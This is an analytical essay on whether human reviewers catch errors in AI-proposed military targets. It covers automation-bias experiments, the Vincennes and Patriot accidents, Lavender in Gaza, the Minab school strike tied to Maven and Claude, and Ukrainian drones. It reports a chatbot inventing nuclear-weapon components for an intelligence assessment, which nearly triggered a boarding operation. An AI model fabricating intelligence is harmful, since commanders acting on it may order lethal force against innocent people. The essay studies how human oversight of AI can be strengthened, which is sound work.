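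A second reviewer gives more protection, at least if that person looks at the evidence before learning what the first one decided. Suppose a strike needs approval from both reviewers, and each misses 20% of the wrongful targets. If their mistakes are independent, both approve only 4% of the wrongful targets. But two people who look at the same misleading picture tend to make the same mistake, so the true figure would lie between 4% and 20%. At 1,000 targets an hour, the army would need 480 reviewers on duty instead of 240. It would also lose more lawful targets, because either reviewer can block a strike. If each wrongly refuses 5% of lawful targets, together they refuse nearly 10%.

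Commanders could also cap the number of targets per day. A cap forces them to start with the most important targets, so junior fighters may be left off the list. The limit on engagements in the UN experts' draft of December 2025 would not have covered targets that software proposes and people approve.

During a large enemy offensive, an army that reached its cap by noon would have to leave lawful targets alone for the rest of the day, and some of its own soldiers might die as a result. Some officers might also treat the cap as a quota to fill. A better cap would depend on how many reviewers are on duty. If each target required 14.4 minutes of one reviewer's time, ten reviewers could approve at most about 42 targets an hour between them. The army could then attack faster by assigning more reviewers.

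## How well people review machine-selected targets

Adding reviewers and giving them more time per target saves lives only if they notice when the machine is wrong. Psychologists have studied both automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject the output even when it deserves trust. Automation bias can lead people to act on bad advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission).

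### Experiments with the public

Early research on automation bias dealt mostly with pilots. Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who studied how operators redirect Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight, applied it to weapons. She warned in 2004 that people short of time tend to stop looking for contrary evidence once a computer has offered a solution.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report the largest experiment on a military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. About 9,000 adults in nine countries judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features obscured. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their first answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether they described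 the adviser as a human analyst or an AI, whether they said its testing was complete, and whether its advice was right.

Respondents changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the differences are modest, and changing an answer is often sensible because the adviser might be right. Many respondents had good reason to take advice, since they got only 53% right in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, even with no time limit and nothing hidden.

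*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. Participants saw eight pictures for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol meaning "enemy" or "civilian". One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants could then change their answer, and finally they chose whether to fire a simulated missile.

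In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58% of the cases where a robot gave a different answer, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54%. In an online version with 423 people, they reversed 67% of the time and accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. They did this even though the robot had told them it could be wrong. They reversed only slightly more often with a talking humanoid than with a plain machine that displayed its answer as text.

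These rates are alarming, but participants had only a fading memory to check the robot's advice against. The experimenters also never told them which answers were right, so they could not discover that the robot's advice was random. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not mean to imitate how armed forces identify targets. Somewhat reassuringly, participants were less willing to reverse an identification of "civilian" than one of "enemy", so people may resist bad advice to kill more than bad advice to spare.

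### Experiments with military participants

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from anyone else, though their own later work gives one. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the original respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

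In trials with the easier aircraft, where people could check the AI's answer against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%) and members of the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct during practice. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for that, but they do not claim to have shown that military training caused it. West Point selects its students, and the cadets took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. They were also students spending about 12 minutes on a survey for a small course bonus, in very different conditions from a night shift in a targeting cell.

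Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they interpret as widespread algorithm aversion. The figure is probably too high. The 516 trials are close to the number expected if the researchers counted every easy trial with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 trials × 4/9 ≈ 524). If so, the "rejections" include trials in which cadets had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer.

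An Australian experiment found that AI advice had no significant effect on decisions to shoot. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested 81 officer cadets in 2024. Each cadet played a gunner protecting colleagues and decided whether to shoot a person shown in 12 short video clips. Some clips carried a correct label of the kind image-recognition software produces, some an incorrect one and some none. The researchers then blurred the footage for a second group, expecting the cadets to rely more on the labels, but again found no significant effect.

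That second group had only 27 members, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Many cadets also said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake, which they would have seen quickly because half of the labels were wrong. Software that armies buy should make far fewer mistakes, so its users may keep trusting it until a mistake kills somebody. A research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

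*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, provides the best evidence against the common fear of automation bias. It reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. One of the researchers, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), adds that participants were more willing to approve strikes when human intelligence officers supplied the information, and complains that people often assert automation bias in targeting without any evidence.

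This study had the right participants and the right kind of software, but reluctance to approve strikes doesn't show that someone can spot the wrongful ones. An officer could distrust the software, refuse many lawful targets, and still approve most of the wrongful ones if nothing on the screen shows that they are wrongful. Participants in an experiment also don't have a headquarters asking for more targets.

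These experiments probably disagree largely because they differed in how much people could check. The Australian cadets watched a person take out a rifle or a camera, and they ignored the labels. The West Point cadets could compare a wing with a guide, and they rarely followed wrong advice. Holbrook's participants could check nothing and usually deferred to the machine, particularly when they were unsure. Those who reversed their decision had initially been about 49% confident on average, compared with 66% for those who kept their original decision. An officer reviewing a picture of a rocket launcher is in a similar position to the cadets. But if the software has flagged a man because of his phone records and daily movements, and the officer sees only a name and a score, the officer is closer to the position of Holbrook's participants.

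Tiredness may make reviewers worse at judging their own accuracy. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* examined people who searched for undersea threats with software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve their performance when they were alert. When they were tired, their detection rate did not fall, but they became more confident in their false alarms. A supervisor who relies on reviewers to say when they are unsure would therefore get worse information late in a shift.

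There is less evidence about language models in targeting. In medicine, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong. Physicians are highly trained and can examine the evidence, so this result counts against the idea that expertise is enough to prevent automation bias. Unlike a label on a video, a language model can also give a fluent reason for a wrong answer.

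### Vincennes and Patriot

In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes misread correct data from their Aegis air-defence system and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to the US Navy's inquiry, the system had correctly recorded the aircraft's altitude and civilian transponder code, but the crew had to work out what they meant. The consoles showed altitude as a number, so operators had to compare successive readings to see that the aircraft was climbing. Under stress, and already expecting an attack, they reported that it was descending. Kahn and colleagues go further than the inquiry, saying that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected this.

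During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, people trusted incorrect data in two accidents involving Patriot missiles. A Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado after the system classified it as a missile, and about ten days later Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18, killing its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe both accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, in which the automated aid made an error and the organisation habitually favoured automatic settings. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and its own communications equipment had not yet arrived, which made it harder to ask anyone else what the object was.

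A better display, such as one with an arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing, might have prevented the Vincennes disaster, and so might practice in reading the data under stress. Neither would have helped the Patriot crew, because the classification itself was wrong. That crew needed a second source of information, such as a link to another radar or to the air-traffic plan, and permission to wait for it.

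The remedies can also work against each other. Training the Patriot crews to distrust their system might have saved the Tornado's crew, but the same training would have made the Vincennes crew even readier to ignore correct data. General advice to trust machines more, or less, is therefore not much use. Crews need to know the conditions in which their particular system goes wrong.

### Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported on Lavender, software that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The report relied on leaked testimony from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. By their account, the army checked a sample of several hundred, found about 10% wrongly identified, and then allowed units to use the lists.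 They said officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was male. They also said that early in the war, commanders permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a junior militant, and in some cases more than 100 in an attack on a senior militant commander.

The Israeli military officially disputed much of this. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must independently examine every target.

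Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They rely on a later investigation by *The Washington Post* and suggest that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders would accept. Both that suggestion and any claim that the officers were typical are inferences by outsiders. The military could largely settle the question by releasing records of how long each file stayed open, but it has not published any.

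If the officers' account is accurate, the 20-second check could not have caught the most important mistakes. It would catch a woman whom Lavender had listed by accident, but not a male civilian who had the same name as a militant or had inherited a militant's old phone. Officers who only had to confirm a target's sex were following a procedure, so their failure to find other errors would not prove that they were biased towards the machine. Kahn and colleagues make the more general point that an order to trust software more than its accuracy warrants is a decision by the organisation. The Israeli experiment does not refute the testimony, because participants who distrust software when free to decide for themselves might still follow such an order.

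### Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). That averages one every 86 seconds, although analysts had prepared many of the targets long before.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, has confirmed that AI systems helped staff process vast amounts of information while humans made the final decision about what to attack, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. More specific claims come from press reports, including the use of Claude through Maven that Kane and Chaudhry (2026) describe in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. Military Times says that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted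 legal justifications for strikes, and that the software generated hundreds of coordinates on the first day. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* instead says that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets that day. Nobody has published figures for how many of these proposals people rejected.

On that first day, American missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 deaths, and the Pentagon's investigators reportedly counted 123 children among the dead. The site had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound, but by 2016 a wall separated the two.

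The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so its findings are known only through leaks to Bloomberg and other outlets. According to Bloomberg's account, as summarised in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, investigators blamed faulty intelligence, old images and heavy dependence on AI. The order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, and the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians. Some personnel at Central Command had relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

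That last finding describes an error of omission, in which people did not check because no warning appeared. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the West Point experiment could not measure such errors. Palantir, which makes Maven, responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence shows its software caused the strike. If Palantir is right about what Maven was supposed to do, the personnel who relied on it expected warnings that it was not designed to give.

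An analyst recorded the change at Minab in 2019, according to The Decoder, which draws on the *Los Angeles Times*, but used a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. Military doctrine includes an optional step in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone did this for Minab.

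In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials who spoke anonymously to Semafor blame people for the strike. They say the compound was probably on a list Central Command had built up over decades, and that human reviewers would normally have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Without comparing new satellite photographs with old ones, those reviewers had little reason to doubt the target. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school.

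This account conflicts less with the leaked investigation than it appears to, because people created the false record and other people then expected software to catch it. Public evidence does not establish whether an AI system proposed the school as a target.

A UN-backed fact-finding mission has made the only official finding so far. It examined the school strike and another in the town of Lamerd that killed 22 people, and reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The report is not binding, and its finding is about the attacks, regardless of what part software played in them.

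In another leaked case from spring 2026, CNN's sources, cited in The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, said that American personnel were preparing to board a Chinese vessel in the Middle East, with aircraft already in the air, when officials found that the intelligence behind the operation was false. The operation was stopped at the last minute. Business Today's *Ghosts in the machine* reports that an analyst in Hawaii had asked a chatbot to assess the ship's cargo, and it invented components for nuclear weapons. Without verifying the result, the analyst used AI again to put it into the standard format for an intelligence report. Commanders trusted the format and did not know that the source was a chatbot, so they could hardly have allowed for its weaknesses.

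### Ukraine

There is good evidence that drones in Ukraine finish attacks by themselves after a pilot has chosen the target, as with the target-lock systems that brigades use to counter jamming. There is much less evidence of strikes on targets that no person chose. The Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* in 2023 that its drones had carried out such attacks on a small scale, but this is a manufacturer's claim about its own product. The claim that a Russian drone picked its own target in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 is inferred from wreckage. Neither side has officially confirmed that it routinely lets drones select targets without approval.

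Automatic targeting still misses many targets, which is one reason to doubt that it is routine. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that it captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. According to Pentagon data cited by Military Times, Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time. A drone that misses its target wastes its flight, so commanders have a selfish reason to keep a pilot.

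Software that proposes targets is probably the bigger issue in Ukraine at present. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report that Avengers, a platform built by the Ukrainian defence ministry, can identify 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, or more than 1,700 a day. Most will be real military vehicles on a front line that many civilians have left, so a mistake is less likely to kill a civilian than one in Gaza.

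### How many wrongful targets get through

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 10% of them are wrong. If human reviewers reject half of the 100 wrong targets and a tenth of the 900 lawful ones, they approve 860 targets. The army attacks those 860, and 50 of the attacks, or nearly 6%, are wrongful.

A single catch rate doesn't show whether reviewers catch some kinds of mistake more often than others. Suppose that for 60 of the 100 wrongful targets the mistake is visible in the image, such as a timber lorry that the software classified as a launcher, and that reviewers catch 80% of these. Suppose the other 40 come from old records, as at Minab, where the image shows the right building but the file is wrong about what the building is, and that reviewers catch only 5% of these. Reviewers then stop 48 + 2 = 50 wrongful targets and miss 12 with visible mistakes and 38 from old records.

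If the army gives its reviewers more time, they might catch 95% of the visible mistakes. Only 3 of those would get through, but so would 38 hidden ones, for a total of 41. If the army instead connects its databases so that reviewers catch half of the hidden mistakes, 12 visible and 20 hidden ones get through, for a total of 32. With these numbers, connecting the databases saves more people than lengthening the reviews.

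Better software may also save fewer people than its lower error rate would suggest. If engineers cut the error rate from 10% to 5%, 50 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong. But if reviewers then trust the software so much that they catch none of these errors, 50 wrongful targets still get through. Nobody has shown that reviewers would relax this much, though research on highly accurate automation suggests they would relax somewhat.

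The arithmetic covers only the options the software presents. In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Eli Talbert warns that AI can determine which options reach a commander before the commander weighs any of them. A reviewer who correctly approves a strike on a house may never learn that every morning the man inside drives alone on an empty road, where an attack would endanger nobody else.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

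The difference between West Point cadets and the public gives some support to the idea that training helps, but a convincing test would assign some officers to a course at random and then measure how many wrong targets they caught. Horowitz and Kahn's curve also suggests that an hour's introduction to AI might move a suspicious officer who knows nothing about it to the level of knowledge at which people trust it most.

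It is doubtful whether armies are doing even this much. Defense One (2026) reports little evidence that the Pentagon is keeping the users of its AI tools sharp or monitoring how the tools affect them. A former senior official who worked on AI in combat told Defense One that the pace of deployment might be the reason. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee the military's responsible use of AI still had most of its posts empty in February 2026.

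Telling reviewers how reliable a system is also changes their decisions, at least if they have some training. The West Point cadets switched answers 8.5% of the time when they were told the adviser had been tested extensively and 4.6% when they were told it was still being tested. The comparable members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behaviour as well-calibrated trust, but the "tested" adviser in their experiment was wrong as often as the other one, so the cadets were relying on a description that did not reflect any difference in accuracy. Showing reviewers a system's uncertainty helps only if the figures come from honest tests in conditions like those of the attack. A figure of "95% certain" that engineers measured in a desert could mislead a careful officer elsewhere more than having no figure.

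The results on explanations are mixed. In the Israeli experiments, features that explained the software's recommendations reduced aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. But Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. An explanation probably helps most when it points to something the officer can check, such as the date of the image.

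Another remedy is to make people form their own judgement before they see the machine's. Psychologists call measures like this "cognitive forcing", and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists several studies of it. In one of the best known, from 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants who had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it followed wrong advice less often than those who simply received it with an explanation. They also liked these designs least. This matters because officers who dislike a procedure will look for ways around it.

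Having reviewers decide before they see the software's proposal is not enough by itself. Holbrook's participants answered before they heard the robot's answer, and most still abandoned their own. An army could record the reviewer's first answer and send the case to another officer whenever the reviewer changes "civilian" to "enemy" after seeing the software's proposal. The second officer could then consider the reviewer's initial doubt, which the approval alone would not show.

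At Minab, even a reviewer who had judged the site without prompting would probably have called it military if the file contained only the old record, so an independent assessment also needs independent information. According to Hindustan Times, Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, and some targeting experts want an automatic check against public maps. These uses of AI seem promising because the software is used to find reasons not to attack. But officers who know that a tool checks for schools may stop checking themselves, a danger described in leaked findings about Minab.

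Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that armies should assess these systems under real conditions of use. One practical way would be to add false targets to the reviewers' queue, safeguarded so that nobody can fire on them, and count how many the reviewers approve. Airport security managers do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary luggage. The false targets would have to include schools with out-of-date files as well as lorries that look like launchers, and the test would have to run at the end of a busy night as well as on a quiet morning. An army would then know what share of false targets its reviewers catch. No army appears to have published this figure.
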